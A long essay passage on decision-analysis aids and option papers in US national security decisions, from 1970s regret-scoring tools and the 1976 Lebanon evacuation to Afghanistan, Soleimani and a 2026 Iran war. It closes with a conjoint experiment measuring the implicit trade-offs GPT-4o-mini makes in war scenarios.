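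OPSEL ("option selection") was for trained users who had three to five hours and a problem in which uncertainty mattered. A third aid, OPGEN, was supposed to generate options, but it started with a stored list of generic options for each type of crisis. Users screened that list, studied the promising entries and could then add their own. Whoever wrote the list therefore influenced the options considered in every later crisis.

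OPSEL scored options by *regret*, meaning how much a decision maker would wish afterwards to have chosen differently. For each possible outcome, the best option gets zero, and the others get up to 100. If P(s) is the probability of outcome s, wᵢ is the weight on objective i, and rᵢ(a, s) is the regret on that objective from choosing option a when s happens, then

expected regret of a = Σₛ P(s) × Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ(a, s)

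The option with the lowest total ranks first. The user can then vary the probabilities, the weights or both.

The firm taught the method using a fictional crisis in which an island called Rambo might have acquired missiles. Students at the Army War College chose among a raid, a warning and waiting, which the instructions explicitly included as an option. They weighted their criteria by swing weighting, which means judging how much it matters to move from the worst outcome to the best on each one.

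CACI, a rival contractor, tried to avoid weights. Its *Executive Aid for Crisis Management* (1978) describes a program that searched 101 past crises, coded for 57 kinds of American action and 48 objectives, and listed the actions that had most often gone with a chosen objective. An officer could use the list to recall a forgotten option, but it gave a president no way to judge how much of one objective to give up for another.

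### Where to put the fleet

Kelly and Gulick's main demonstration comes from a real crisis during the Lebanese civil war. In May 1976, twelve intelligence and operations officers at US European Command headquarters had to recommend how ready the Sixth Fleet should be to evacuate Americans and others from Lebanon. After several hours of discussion, they had four options for the fleet: carry on as normal, train in the eastern Mediterranean, wait off the Lebanese coast, or wait there with extra communications and airlift. About half the officers wanted the fleet to carry on as normal. The rest wanted something stronger but disagreed about what.

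They used decision aids of the same type as OPSEL and scored the postures on four objectives. The printed weights were 43 percent for the risk to the people awaiting evacuation, 30 for political embarrassment, 17 for lost readiness and 9 for lost flexibility. (Kelly and Gulick also say the officers rated the first two 100 and 80, but the printed weights imply 100 and 70.) Combining the printed regrets and weights gives the totals below, where lower is better. In a "permissive" evacuation, a stable government would keep the evacuation force safe. In a "nonpermissive" one, the force would have to fight its way in and out.

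| Posture | No evacuation | Permissive, 300 people | Permissive, 2,000 people | Nonpermissive, 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 16 | 31 | 73 |
| Training in the eastern Mediterranean | 9 | 9 | 11 | 57 |
| Waiting off Lebanon | 24 | 22 | 22 | 30 |
| Waiting with extra support | 29 | 26 | 26 | 26 |

A fifth outcome, a nonpermissive evacuation of 6,000 people, also favored the strongest posture. Waiting off Lebanon was not the best choice in any column, so an officer who planned only for the most likely outcome would never have picked it. But it was never very bad, and it ranked first over a wide range of probabilities. Training in the eastern Mediterranean was best in two columns but never ranked first once the officers allowed for uncertainty.

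The computer varied the chance of an evacuation in steps of ten percentage points, which gave the officers a rule. They should recommend the normal posture if the chance was 40 percent or less, the strongest if it was above about 70 percent, and waiting off Lebanon in between. After considering the coming Lebanese elections, what Syria might do and whether Israel would respond, the intelligence officers estimated the chance at around 50 percent, so the analysis recommended waiting off the coast.

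That recommendation was more fragile than the rule suggests. The normal posture's expected regret rises from 0 when an evacuation is impossible to 57 when it is certain, while the regret of waiting off Lebanon rises only from 24 to 27. If *q* is the chance of an evacuation, the two are equal when

57*q* = 24 + 3*q*, or *q* = 0.44

The estimate of 50 percent was only six points above this flip point, and it rested on a chain of guesses about three governments. The weights mattered just as much. An admiral worried about lost training could easily have asked to raise the weight on readiness from 17 percent to about 20. By the printed figures, that change would have put the normal posture first, with the other weights kept in proportion.

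Twelve staff officers decided how much political embarrassment should count compared with danger to civilians by imagining how unhappy "a decision maker" would be. No political leader took part. Kelly and Gulick don't record whether the command adopted the posture or whether anyone in Washington saw the weights.

The paper reports that the officers disagreed very little about the regrets and not much about the weights, even though they had disagreed about the answer. It attributes this to the method's narrow questions, which leave less room for misunderstanding. This explanation is plausible, and such agreement would help a divided staff. It may also be easy to agree on a weight before anyone can see which option it favors.

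Scoring took about three hours, so a staff can do this during a crisis that lasts for days. A greater worry is that officers will seldom change their minds if they respond to the analysis as Kelly and Gulick expect. Kelly and Gulick write that officers will gain confidence if the analysis supports what they already think, and will "no doubt" hold back and collect more data if it doesn't.

### How President Ford decided a month later

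The demonstration covers only the fleet's posture. In June, President Ford decided how to get people out, and he made that decision in a very different way.

On June 16, 1976, kidnappers killed the US ambassador, Francis Meloy, his economic counselor and their driver. President Ford ordered an evacuation of any American who wished to leave, at first by road to Damascus, according to Time's *Lebanon*. On June 17, he met his advisers in the Cabinet Room. Those present included Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the deputy defense secretary and the director of the CIA, according to the caption of the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's photograph *Meeting on the Lebanon Situation* (1976).

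George Lambrakis, Meloy's deputy, was left in charge of the embassy. By his account in *Diplomacy Can Save Day*, the Navy proposed landing Marines, and he found out only because the British chargé d'affaires stormed into his office to protest. He sent an urgent telegram to Washington. An assistant secretary of state called back to say that the president was about to decide, and asked for Lambrakis's opinion. Lambrakis said that he and the British both opposed the landing, which Washington hadn't realized the British knew about.

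Fifteen minutes later, while Lambrakis was consulting his senior staff, the official rang again to ask for his views in writing. Lambrakis replied that everyone at the embassy, including the military attaché, opposed a landing, which would create "all sorts of new problems". Ford decided against the landing.

In an earlier interview, excerpted in ADST's *A Completely Lawless Place* (2013), a collection of diplomats' recollections, Lambrakis said that his telegram "apparently swung the balance". The "apparently" is warranted because he was in Beirut, not with Ford, and was speaking 26 years later about an episode in which he comes out well. Both accounts are his, so neither corroborates the other.

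White House papers from that week support parts of the story. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *6/18/76* (1976), a file kept by Ford's counselor John Marsh, contains a paper that urges the president to show "forceful resolve". It proposes moving the fleet, flying combat aircraft over Lebanon and alerting airborne troops. Its first point is that the ambassador's death could seriously affect American domestic politics. A script in the same file for telephone calls to Congress says that shelling had blocked the road to Damascus and that the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) had agreed to an evacuation by sea, which would be an administrative operation, not a combat one.

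On June 20, the Navy sent in unarmed landing craft and evacuated about 120 people, by Lambrakis's count. Armed Palestinians and their Lebanese allies guarded the beach. Kissinger had promised Israel not to talk to the Palestinians, so the Americans had arranged this protection through intermediaries, mainly the Egyptians.

None of the columns in the May analysis describes that evacuation. The officers had assumed that the force would have to fight unless a stable government controlled the area. They hadn't considered that an armed group the United States refused to speak to might protect the landing. The nearest column is the small permissive evacuation, for which training in the eastern Mediterranean would have been the best posture. Waiting off the coast wasn't necessarily a mistake, since nobody knew in May what would happen in June, but changing the weights would not have revealed the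 missing outcome.

If Lambrakis is right about his influence, new information about the options changed Ford's decision. The president learned that a close ally objected and that his own people on the spot, including a colonel, thought a landing was unnecessary. A consequence table could have had a row for an unopposed evacuation and a column for the allies' reaction, but someone would still have had to telephone Beirut to fill them in. There would have been no time to use OPSEL, because the president was about to decide and there were fifteen minutes between calls.

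### Bargaining over the Panama Canal and oil tankers

Treaty talks suit these methods better because negotiators have time to prepare and must compare many issues at once. Kelly and Peterson (1975), in *Decision Theory Research*, summarize a model built to support the US team negotiating a new Panama Canal treaty. They criticize ordinary bargaining for going issue by issue and often getting stuck on legal and historical grievances.

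Bargaining over several issues together can benefit both sides because they may care about different ones. In an invented example, the United States gives a weight of 0.5 to its rights to defend the canal and 0.2 to the length of the treaty, while Panama's weights are the other way round. If they split both issues evenly, each side gets 0.35, but each gets 0.5 if the United States gets its way on defense and Panama gets its way on length.

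The analysts scored possible treaties for both sides and drew the frontier. This frontier, unlike the one for the strait, depends on weights, because each axis is one side's total weighted score. It also depends on American estimates of Panama's values, because the people who built the model worked for the US side.

The length of the treaty shows how such a model can help. The existing treaty gave the United States its rights in perpetuity, but the model gave full value to any term of fifty years or more and gradually less to shorter terms. The United States could therefore offer what looked like a large concession, replacing perpetual rights with a fifty-year term, without losing any value by its own scores. It could then trade further years for things it wanted more.

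Kelly and Peterson credit the model to intelligence analysts. They write that it was a valuable tool for the negotiating teams in forming US policy and that senior authorities accepted it. They don't say whether those authorities changed any weights. The detailed reports were classified, and the summary gives no weights. The two countries signed new treaties in 1977, and American control of the canal ended on the last day of 1999, well before fifty years had passed. That outcome fits the idea of trading away years, but diplomats could have thought of that trade without a model.

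The firm's work on oil tankers is the clearest example of negotiators using a model to find a compromise. The United States had little time to prepare for an international conference on tanker safety and pollution, and many of the measures were disputed. *Negotiation of International Oil Tanker Standards* (Ulvila and Snider, 1980) describes the firm's value model, which included the views of many participating countries. Analysts and negotiators revised it together as they prepared. The negotiators used it to evaluate proposals, anticipate what other governments would want and explain their position to American interest groups. It also helped them identify a compromise very similar to the one the conference adopted.

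The match is impressive, but a good forecast of the other delegations' positions would have produced it even if the American weights were poor. Officials worked on the weights. According to Phillips, in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, the Coast Guard and the State Department cooperated on the effort, with President Carter's support. There is no sign that Carter chose the weights himself.

Phillips adds that tanker spills fell from more than 750 in the 1970s to 17 in the 2020s. But the 2020s aren't over, and other rules and better ships introduced over the intervening half century could also explain the decline. At most, the model helped somewhat in reaching one agreement.

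### Recommendations for the White House

Two other projects came closer to the president. In the first, National Security Council staff wanted a strategy for securing more oil from a Middle Eastern producer. Kelly and Peterson describe three options: keep existing policy, change it radically in the producer's favor, or do something in between. Specialists on economics, oil and the region, along with CIA experts, supplied the data. The model compared the options' effects on the balance of payments, on relations with Europe and Japan, on relations with Israel and pro-Israel sentiment at home, and on other oil producers.

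Concern about oil favored changing the policy, while the effects on allies and on pro-Israel sentiment counted against the radical option, so the middle option became more attractive to policymakers. This is one of the few documented cases in which analysts included alliances and domestic opinion in the model instead of leaving them to be considered afterwards. But a middle option often looks sensible when placed between no change and an extreme one, so it is hard to tell how much of its appeal came from the model.

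In the second project, the president's national security adviser wanted to know how strictly to limit computer sales to the Soviet bloc. The Council on International Economic Policy, a White House body, ran a long study, and at the end the firm built a model to organize the results. The model scored six options on criteria that included trade gains and how allied governments would respond. The options had similar scores, and varying the experts' judgments changed the scores little.

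Kelly and Peterson say that the model was consistent with the council's final recommendations to the president and apparently influenced them. By their account, the president received recommendations, and only the council and its experts saw the trade-offs. The near tie was arguably the most useful finding for a political leader. If six policies are about equally good on everything in the model, the leader can choose among them for reasons the model left out and lose little on what it included. A single recommendation would not show the leader that this choice exists.

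### Nuclear waste and weights from the public

The fullest account of who set the weights comes from a British decision about radioactive waste. The decision was not military, but it was just as contentious, and its consequences will last much longer. In 2003, ministers set up a committee to recommend what to do with the country's waste, in a way that would "inspire public confidence". A national survey then produced such varied opinions that the committee didn't know how to use them.

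According to Phillips, decision analysts turned the survey into 26 criteria. Outside experts scored nine options, six for storage and three for deep disposal, on scales with fixed ends. Older and younger citizens, local governments, campaign groups, learned societies and others set the weights, using cards to compare the swings from the bottom to the top of each scale. Different people did the scoring and the weighting, as the British civil service guide recommends.

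Deep disposal came first under every group's average weights. It stayed first, by a smaller margin, when the analysts used the experts' pessimistic scores for it and optimistic scores for the alternatives. All nine members of the committee then agreed for the first time. One of them, a former chair of Greenpeace in Britain, had said he would never accept deep disposal. When Phillips asked why he had changed his mind, he said that all the other options were worse.

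The committee met once more without the analysts, wrote up its reasoning in words and sent 15 recommendations to the environment secretary, David Miliband, in July 2006. In October, he announced that the government would bury the waste deep underground and invite local councils to volunteer sites. The government still hadn't chosen a site in 2025.

Miliband doesn't appear to have changed any weights, but he had less need to because every group's values led to the same option. Accepting it didn't mean deferring to a hidden judgment about whose values counted. If the groups had disagreed, a minister would have needed to see much more. Group averages can also hide people with unusual values. The analysis compared ways of managing waste, not places to put it, so the question of whose town would take the waste still had to be settled afterwards.

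### Judging whether the decisions were better

These cases show that officials can produce weights, that a staff can score a crisis in an afternoon, and that an analysis sometimes changes a committed opponent's mind. None shows that the models improved governments' decisions, because nobody knows what the same officials would have done without them.

The Pentagon considered testing whether the decision aids helped. Kelly and Gulick report that comparing a group that used the aids with one that did not was impractical because the Joint Operations Division had too few people and too little slack. They proposed that an independent evaluator spend about four months with the staff instead. Users and observers would score the aids on fifteen criteria, none of which measured whether events turned out well. The criteria included how many options the staff considered, how easy the software was to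 use, and whether the choice matched the decision maker's values.

A European decision about vaccines illustrates a good reason for that omission. In August 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, a small team at the European Medicines Agency compared approving new vaccines at the end of September with waiting a month for more safety data. Phillips reports that their model predicted about 75,000 fewer deaths and serious illnesses with the earlier date. Waiting would have been the better choice in the model only if the chance that the disease would stay moderate, given a delay, was above 84 percent, which nobody at the first meeting believed. The agency approved the vaccines in September, and the pandemic turned out to be milder than people had feared. That outcome doesn't prove whether early approval was right or wrong, because one would need many such decisions to tell good judgment from luck.

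Phillips thinks the model helped the agency only by letting it justify an early approval. That may be a common use. Brown (2009), in *Working with Policy Makers on Their Choices*, looks back on forty years of advising officials on defense, energy and foreign policy, and focuses on clients who wanted to justify their decisions and influence other people's, as well as improve their own. Justifying a decision has some value because it puts the reasons on record, where others can challenge them. But a client who has already decided has a motive to adjust the weights until the model supports that decision.

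The person with the authority to decide rarely handled the weights. The best example of a leader trying out his own judgments comes from business. Robb Wilmot, who ran Britain's largest computer company, had to decide how to spend £200 million on alternatives to mainframes. A few days after his managers had built a model, he sat down with Phillips and had him change one judgment after another to see how the results changed. Wilmot suddenly told Phillips to close the computer because he knew what to do, but Phillips never learned what he decided.

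Wilmot had days to think, and most of the government projects had longer. Only the Lebanon analysis dealt with a military crisis as it unfolded, and it did not go beyond the staff. The War College could have used the Rambo exercise to test the model's effect on decisions. It had classes of senior officers and an invented crisis that it could run as often as it liked, so it could have given the model to a random half of each class and compared their decisions with the other half's.

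## What the record of presidents choosing among options shows

Presidents have seldom used decision models, but they regularly choose from ordinary option papers. Memoirs, leaks and official denials describe some of these papers in enough detail to examine whether seeing more options gives a president more control. The best-documented decisions are the controversial ones, and most of the people who described them had reputations to protect.

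### Why presidents ask for options and receive a plan

Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes (2016), in *Mending the Broken Dialogue*, trace much of the friction between presidents and generals to training and institutions. Presidents want several options early, while officers learn to give one recommendation after detailed planning.

Because civilians want to know the costs before they settle on a goal, they treat the first plan as a starting point for discussion. Even asking for options can be risky. When George W. Bush was considering an intervention in Darfur, in western Sudan, military advisers refused to discuss options until they had a formal order to plan. Civilian officials assumed the order would leak immediately, so they never gave it.

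Officers also have good reasons for their caution. A plan that the forces can't carry out is bad advice, so the staff must work out which units are free, how fast they can move and what supplies they need. Staffs often have time to plan only one course of action thoroughly, so they add "high" and "low" variants in less detail. Weak alternatives can therefore reach a president without anyone intending to mislead him. When civilians demand a quick answer, officers estimate conservatively, and one former State Department official complained that the choice was always "nonintervention or World War III".

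Officers also learn to expect a standard set of options. *Preparing Senior Officers and Their Counterparts for Interagency National Security Decisionmaking* (Collins, 2020) quotes an interview in which General Martin Dempsey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described the routine. The staff draws up a high-risk, a medium-risk and a low-risk plan, he said, and "we pick the middle risk option and execute."

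Dempsey himself did better on Syria. In a short public letter to a senator, he set out five military options, each with a different end state and its own costs and risks. By then the Pentagon had been planning for 25 months. Davidson and colleagues want planners to offer rough estimates like these much sooner. Officers worry that a rough option may prove unworkable, but flip points would show which figures to check first.

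### Afghanistan, 2009

President Obama chaired ten meetings on Afghanistan between September 13 and November 23, 2009, according to an officials' briefing reported by Bergen. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander there, wanted about 40,000 more troops. The military's proposals varied widely in size. In *Why did the Pentagon ever give Trump the option of killing Soleimani?*, Friend, Karlin and Schulman, who had all worked on such decisions in government, cite these proposals as an example of a "Goldilocks" menu, with one option too mild, one too extreme and one just right.

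The options differed much less in how long the troops would stay. A reader's comment at Small Wars Journal (2010), summarizing a newspaper extract from Bob Woodward's book on the review, describes two options that each added 40,000 troops and kept them there until 2016. A comment is weak evidence, but this one fits the reporting on Obama's complaints. In October he had asked for a plan to send troops quickly and start withdrawing them on a fixed date. According to The Gazette's *In review of Afghan strategy, Obama held out for faster surge*, he was still looking at charts that irritated him on November 11. He held up one that showed reinforcements arriving over 18 months and American forces staying for years. The Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2009) carried an account in which he told his advisers, "I want this pushed to the left."

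The arithmetic shows why he cared about the timing. Keeping 40,000 extra troops in Afghanistan for six years takes 240,000 troop-years. Sending 30,000 for the same period takes 180,000, while sending 40,000 for two years takes only 80,000. A set of options that varied only the number of troops would have left out the shorter deployment, which reduces troop-years the most.

On December 1, Obama announced that he would send 30,000 troops and begin withdrawing them in July 2011. He also dictated the details of the strategy in a six-page "terms sheet", according to Small Wars Journal's *Woodward describes Obama’s incoherent “terms sheet”* (2010). Officials told reporters, accurately, that he had chosen the fastest deployment among his options, but he had spent weeks trying to get a faster one added.

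Accounts disagree about who prevailed. Woodward's *Military thwarted president seeking choice in Afghanistan* (2010) reports that Obama told aides that military leaders were "really cooking this thing in the direction they wanted." Small Wars Journal's *Book review* (2010) concludes that he gave in to them. But Obama approved three-quarters of the troops McChrystal wanted, on a timetable closer to Obama's own. The officers may have had an honest reason for pushing one answer. If they believed that only a large, long deployment could work, presenting a short one as equally promising would have misled him.

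Obama learned some of what the options would require outside the troop charts or after the main debate was over. A private budget memo put the cost of an expanded presence at $1 trillion over ten years, about the same as his health care plan. After the review settled on 30,000 troops, the Pentagon asked for 4,500 more (15 percent) as "enablers", the support troops that combat units need. Obama said he was done with this, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates was so angry at the second-guessing that he came closer to resigning than on any other day in the job. A civilian comparing totals had no reason to expect the extra troops, though an officer would have.

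### Iran, 2019 and 2020

After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, the Pentagon gave President Trump several options for retaliation and noted which would probably kill Iranians. He approved the most damaging one, then canceled it hours later when he heard it might kill up to 150 people, according to the summary of Mark Esper's memoir in the Iran Times (2022). Esper, who was about to become defense secretary, was dismayed that Trump didn't switch to a milder option.

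By October, Esper was showing Trump a "heat chart", described in Raw Story's *Pence and Pompeo described as 'Warhawks'*. It arranged the options along a bar that turned from yellow to red as they became more escalatory, with estimated civilian and military casualties at the bottom. This is the closest thing to a trade-off display in these cases. Esper also used it to steer Trump, often pointing to the words "No war with Iran" in large letters at the top when he discussed the harsher options. It is fair for an adviser to remind a president of his own goal. But by Esper's description, the bar ranked the options only by escalation, and a leader also needs to see what each one would achieve.

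Two months later, Trump decided to kill Qassem Soleimani, the general who ran Iran's operations abroad. On December 27, 2019, an attack by an Iranian-backed militia had killed an American contractor in Iraq. Officials offered Trump strikes on Iranian ships, missile facilities or the militia. They also included the option of killing Soleimani, mainly to make the other choices seem reasonable, according to a New York Times report that Firstpost reprinted. Trump at first chose to strike the militia. After protesters attacked the US embassy in Baghdad, he chose to kill Soleimani, which stunned top Pentagon officials.

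The Pentagon disputed this story. A spokeswoman for General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called some of the characterizations false but didn't say which. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon vigorously defends Trump’s decision to kill top Iranian general* quotes Esper telling reporters, "We didn't put any option on the table that we didn't believe in." At another briefing, a reporter asked what the options were and whether they included not striking. Esper declined to discuss them, according to a transcript from CENTCOM, the U.S. military headquarters for the Middle East.

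General Kenneth McKenzie, who led CENTCOM at the time, gives a more detailed account in *Inside the decision to assassinate Iran’s ruthless general*, a Middle East Transparent article adapted from his memoir. His staff had been developing plans to kill Soleimani since the spring. On December 28, he recommended targets only in Iraq and Syria, including four supply sites and three people, one of them Soleimani. He forwarded options in Yemen, the Red Sea and southern Iran without recommending them. He preferred the supply sites, and he sent a separate paper on how Iran might respond if the United States killed Soleimani.

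The months of work on the option make it hard to call it a throwaway. But officials can also use a workable plan to make other options look better, and McKenzie was not in the room when Milley and Esper briefed the president. McKenzie's dates also conflict with the newspaper's version. He received Trump's order on December 29, two days before the attack on the embassy, so anger at the television pictures can't explain the original order. According to The Dispatch, Esper remembers a contingency plan to kill Soleimani if Iran escalated further, and says that he and Milley pushed lesser targets. He also says that the whole national security team supported the final decision.

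The officials disagreed about facts more than values. Some said Soleimani was planning an attack that could kill hundreds, while another called the intelligence thin. McKenzie writes that Trump's advisers expected no retaliation from Iran, a view that nobody at CENTCOM or in the intelligence community shared. To use invented figures, if the planned attack would certainly kill 200 people and a war with Iran would kill 10,000, killing Soleimani saves lives only if it raises the chance of war by less than two percentage points. If the planned attack is only 50 percent likely, the limit falls to one point. Trump would have seen from a page showing these limits that his decision depended on two estimates his own officials disputed.

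Iran fired 16 missiles at bases housing American troops, and no full-scale war followed. McKenzie still thinks Trump made the right decision. The outcome can't show whether the risk of a full-scale war was one percent or twenty.

### The options before the 2026 war

By February 2026, Trump's options for attacking Iran varied widely, at least in scale. They ranged from a small first strike, meant to force a nuclear deal, to a weeklong campaign to bring down the government, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by To Vima. JNS's *Trump weighing initial limited strikes on Iran to force a deal* reported that he had also seen plans to kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Khamenei's son.

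General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Trump that munitions shortages and a lack of allied support would add significant risk to an attack on Iran, according to the Daily Herald's *Trump's top general foresees acute risks in an attack on Iran*. Axios's *Trump's top general warns of Iran strike risks* (2026) cites sources who said Caine saw a danger of American casualties and a long entanglement. Other officials worried that Iranian retaliation would endanger allies in the region.

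None of these reports gives the expected deaths under each option, the chance of a wider war, or what each ally would do. It isn't clear whether Trump saw such estimates side by side. The reports rely heavily on anonymous sources, and several repeat the same few newspaper stories.

The fullest account is a New York Times reconstruction, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026). On February 11, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu pitched a joint war on Iran to Trump. Overnight, American analysts split the pitch into four aims. They judged that the United States could kill Khamenei and cripple Iran's ability to threaten its neighbors, but that a popular uprising and a new secular government were unrealistic. Trump answered that regime change would be "their problem". In effect, his advisers had run a crude sensitivity test, in which removing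 two of the four aims didn't change his preference.

Caine did what critics of the phrase "best military advice" recommend. He presented options and risks, kept asking "And then what?", and said it wasn't his role to tell the president what to do. To some listeners, he seemed to argue every side at once. He would warn about one part of the operation and then mention that the United States had an almost unlimited supply of cheap precision bombs. Trump seemed to think the supply of bombs canceled out the warning.

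A table would have made that mistake harder by putting bombs and interceptors in separate columns. Bombs determine how much damage the United States can do to Iran, while interceptors, which were scarce, determine how long it can protect its troops and allies from Iranian missiles. The most useful flip point would have been the number of weeks the war could last before a limited strike, or no strike, became the better choice. Caine warned that a major campaign would drain the stockpiles and that Iran might block the Strait of Hormuz, but Trump assumed that Iran would give in before that happened. The staff could have given him the number of weeks, and even if he ignored it, he would have known that his choice depended on a short war.

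At the last meeting, on February 26, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Caine explained the sequence of attacks, and Trump asked everyone for their views. Vice President JD Vance called the war a bad idea but promised his support. Caine gave no opinion. Trump approved the operation the next afternoon.

Even less is publicly known about the options during the war. In July, Vance and Caine raised concerns about escalation as the bombing paused, according to Scripps News' *Vance, Caine raised concerns about escalating war in Iran* (2026). By August, Caine was privately warning that airpower alone was unlikely to achieve Trump's aims, Ynet's *Trump’s top general seeks Iran war ‘off-ramp’ as US military options narrow* reported. He also kept telling Trump that the military could inflict massive damage, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Chairman of Joint Chiefs*, so the earlier confusion could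 easily have happened again. In late October, the CENTCOM commander briefed Trump on new strike options, but it wasn't clear afterwards whether Trump had decided to restart the war, according to Al-Monitor's *CENTCOM chief briefs Trump on Iran strike options* (2026).

### How an option set can steer a leader

The simplest way to steer a president's choice is to put extreme options on either side of a favored middle one. Killing Soleimani was probably not a dominated option, since no other target offered would have hurt Iran's operations abroad as much. A frontier display with flip points would therefore have included the option of killing him and shown which estimates made it the best choice. It couldn't have shown why an adviser included that option. The adviser's motive matters less if the staff has costed every option properly and is ready to carry it out. Friend and colleagues warn that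 throwaway options get less planning and that leaders don't always know which options are throwaways.

Near-identical options give the appearance of choice. A chart plotting troop numbers against the date of return for the Afghanistan options would have shown the problem at once, because no option would have appeared at the early dates. The choice of axes matters, though, because the same options could have looked well spread out if the staff had plotted troop numbers against the chance of success. Flip points wouldn't have helped much either, because the plan Obama wanted wasn't among those being compared.

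Neither tool can show that the option of not acting has been left out. Before the 2026 war, Secretary of State Marco Rubio preferred to continue maximum pressure on Iran, and Trump's envoys said a deal would take months. Officials discussed both options, but no public account describes a page that compared their effects on deaths, oil supply and Iran's missile production with those of the strikes. Netanyahu argued that inaction was riskier than action. He could have been right, but testing his claim would have required a row for inaction, like the one missing from the strait table.

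A table of every option's downsides is most useful when advisers would otherwise state them for only some options, because it makes the gaps visible. The treasury and energy secretaries were not in the small group that planned the 2026 war, although they would have to manage the largest oil supply disruption in history. An empty column for oil prices might have prompted someone to call them. In 2019, Esper and Milley presented downsides selectively to encourage caution. When Trump wanted the harshest option against Iran, they described the troop deployments it would require until he backed off. With a complete table, they would also have had to estimate the downsides of doing nothing.

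A filled cell can still be wrong, as the 4,500 missing enablers showed, and a president with a single source of advice has no second estimate to compare it with. In Yorktown Institute's *The President's Military Options Are Dangerously Limited*, Seth Cropsey objects to the reliance on Caine as the only official source of military advice. As of late February, Trump hadn't spoken to the CENTCOM commander since the crisis began in early January.

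### When the leader does the steering

Presidents also shape the advice they receive, which complicates the assumption so far that advisers constrain them. In late 2006, George W. Bush overruled his military and defense advisers on Iraq and sought military advice outside the chain of command. He then ordered a troop surge, which Collins considers highly successful for the next few years. Bush gained control by looking beyond the official options, and a better presentation of those options might not have helped him.

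Trump had effectively made up his mind weeks before the final meeting in 2026, according to several of his advisers. Vance preferred no strikes, but he argued for limited ones when he thought Trump would probably act, and recommended overwhelming force once a large campaign seemed certain. A staff that can anticipate the president's decision this well could also choose weights for an analysis that lead to the answer he wants.

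Leaders may avoid stating the trade-off. When the commentator Tucker Carlson asked Trump how he knew the war with Iran would be okay, he replied, "Because it always is." Fortune (2026) reported that after the war began, the administration's stated reasons shifted among Iran's nuclear program, its missiles, its proxies, its government and Israel. An analyst can't draw a frontier until someone states the objectives. Rubio came closest to making Trump name them. He identified a flip point without any software when he told Trump not to attack if the goal was regime change, but said that destroying the missile program was achievable.

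Some of a president's motives would never appear as a column in a table of options. Iran had plotted to kill Trump, and he could become the first president to bring down its clerical government. In the Soleimani case, aides said Trump worried about looking weak. Obama told his advisers that he didn't want to be visiting wounded soldiers for another eight years. That motive is also personal, but a column for casualties would capture much of it.

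Leaders do sometimes act on the consequences they are shown, contrary to the strong version of this objection. Trump canceled the 2019 strike over an estimate of 150 deaths. In 2026, he postponed an operation after Gulf partners warned of possible attacks, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's top general seeks path out of Iran war* (2026). Caine's warnings about munitions and the strait had less effect, perhaps because they mattered only in a long war and Trump expected a short one. If so, a display can change a leader's choice when he believes the estimates, but when he doesn't, his advisers first have to argue for the estimates.

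The timing of casualty estimates matters too. In June 2019, Trump called off the strike when the planes were already in the air. If he had seen the estimate of 150 deaths when he chose that option, alongside estimates for the milder ones, he could have picked one of those instead, as Esper had hoped.

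## What tests of AI systems reveal about their hidden weights

If a president asks an AI adviser how it weighed the risk of a wider war, its answer may not describe how it reached its recommendation. Researchers therefore test what trade-offs these systems make in practice.

A staff can print the reward table of a planning program like Corbett's, let the leader correct the weights and rerun the program. A language model has only learned parameters, none of which sets how much a sailor's life counts in its choices. Analysts have to infer that from the choices themselves, much as economists infer how much drivers value an hour from the tolls they will pay to save one.

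### One question asked 64,000 times

The most direct test for military decisions is a *conjoint experiment*, in which a researcher varies several features of a description independently and measures how much each one changes the answer. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) ran one on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Five scenarios, including a preemptive war and a humanitarian intervention, put the model in the role of the leader of a nuclear-armed power. Each scenario varied seven features with two levels each, which gave 128 combinations per scenario and 640 vignettes in all. He ran each vignette 100 times and asked for a score from 0 (definitely don't invade) to 100 (definitely invade).

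The average score was 35. The table shows how much it changed when one feature moved from its first level to its second.

| Feature | First level | Second level | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic support | 25% | 65% | +25.6 |
| Chance of victory | 30% or less | 70% or more | +22.9 |
| International condemnation | Limited | Universal | −8.9 |
| Military deaths | 1,000 or fewer | 10,000 or more | −7.6 |
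| Economic loss | 2% of GDP or less | 5% or more | −6.5 |
| Civilian deaths | 5,000 or fewer | 10,000 or more | −5.7 |
| Window of opportunity | Stable for a year | Closing soon | +1.1 |

In Chupilkin's estimates, domestic support and the chance of victory each have between 2.6 and 4.5 times the effect of each cost. This is a wider gap than he describes, since he says the costs have around half the effect of those two benefits. Together, all four costs at their worst lower the score by 28.8 points, only slightly more than strong domestic support raises it.

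An analyst gets exchange rates by dividing each effect by the size of the change that produced it. A rise of 40 percentage points in domestic support adds 25.6 to the score, or 0.64 per point. Nine thousand more military deaths subtract 7.6, or 0.85 per thousand. One point of domestic support therefore offsets about 757 soldiers' deaths, a figure that might well make a leader stop reading the advice.

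The same division shows that civilian deaths lower the score more than military deaths do, by 1.14 per thousand compared with 0.85. Doubling civilian deaths also lowers the score more than doubling military deaths does. Chupilkin finds it concerning that civilian deaths matter least to the model of all the costs, but that result comes from the ranges, because the military figure rises by 9,000 deaths and the civilian figure by only 5,000. The same problem made equal weights misleading in the island case.

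### Where the inference fails

These exchange rates are rough. "10,000 or more" could mean 10,000 deaths or 100,000, and two levels can't show whether the effect is linear. The vignettes also leave out the chance of a wider war, so they give no exchange rate for the main trade-off in the strait.

The wording of the scenarios also makes the scores hard to interpret. All five end with the question of whether to order an invasion of Country B. In one of them, Country B is a partner that has asked for help against an invader, so the question as printed is whether to invade the country the plan would defend. That scenario got the highest average score, 43. The model may have ignored the wording and answered whether to defend Country B, but the score alone isn't enough to tell.

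The costs had about twice as much effect when domestic support was high as when it was low. Chupilkin contrasts this with the usual view that popular leaders can disregard casualties, but he also suggests a simpler explanation, that low support pushes the score toward zero and leaves the other features little room to matter. The exchange rates fit this explanation because they hardly change with support, which also makes the difference less of a problem than it looks. A high chance of victory had 3.0 times the effect of high military deaths when support was high, and 3.1 times when it was low.

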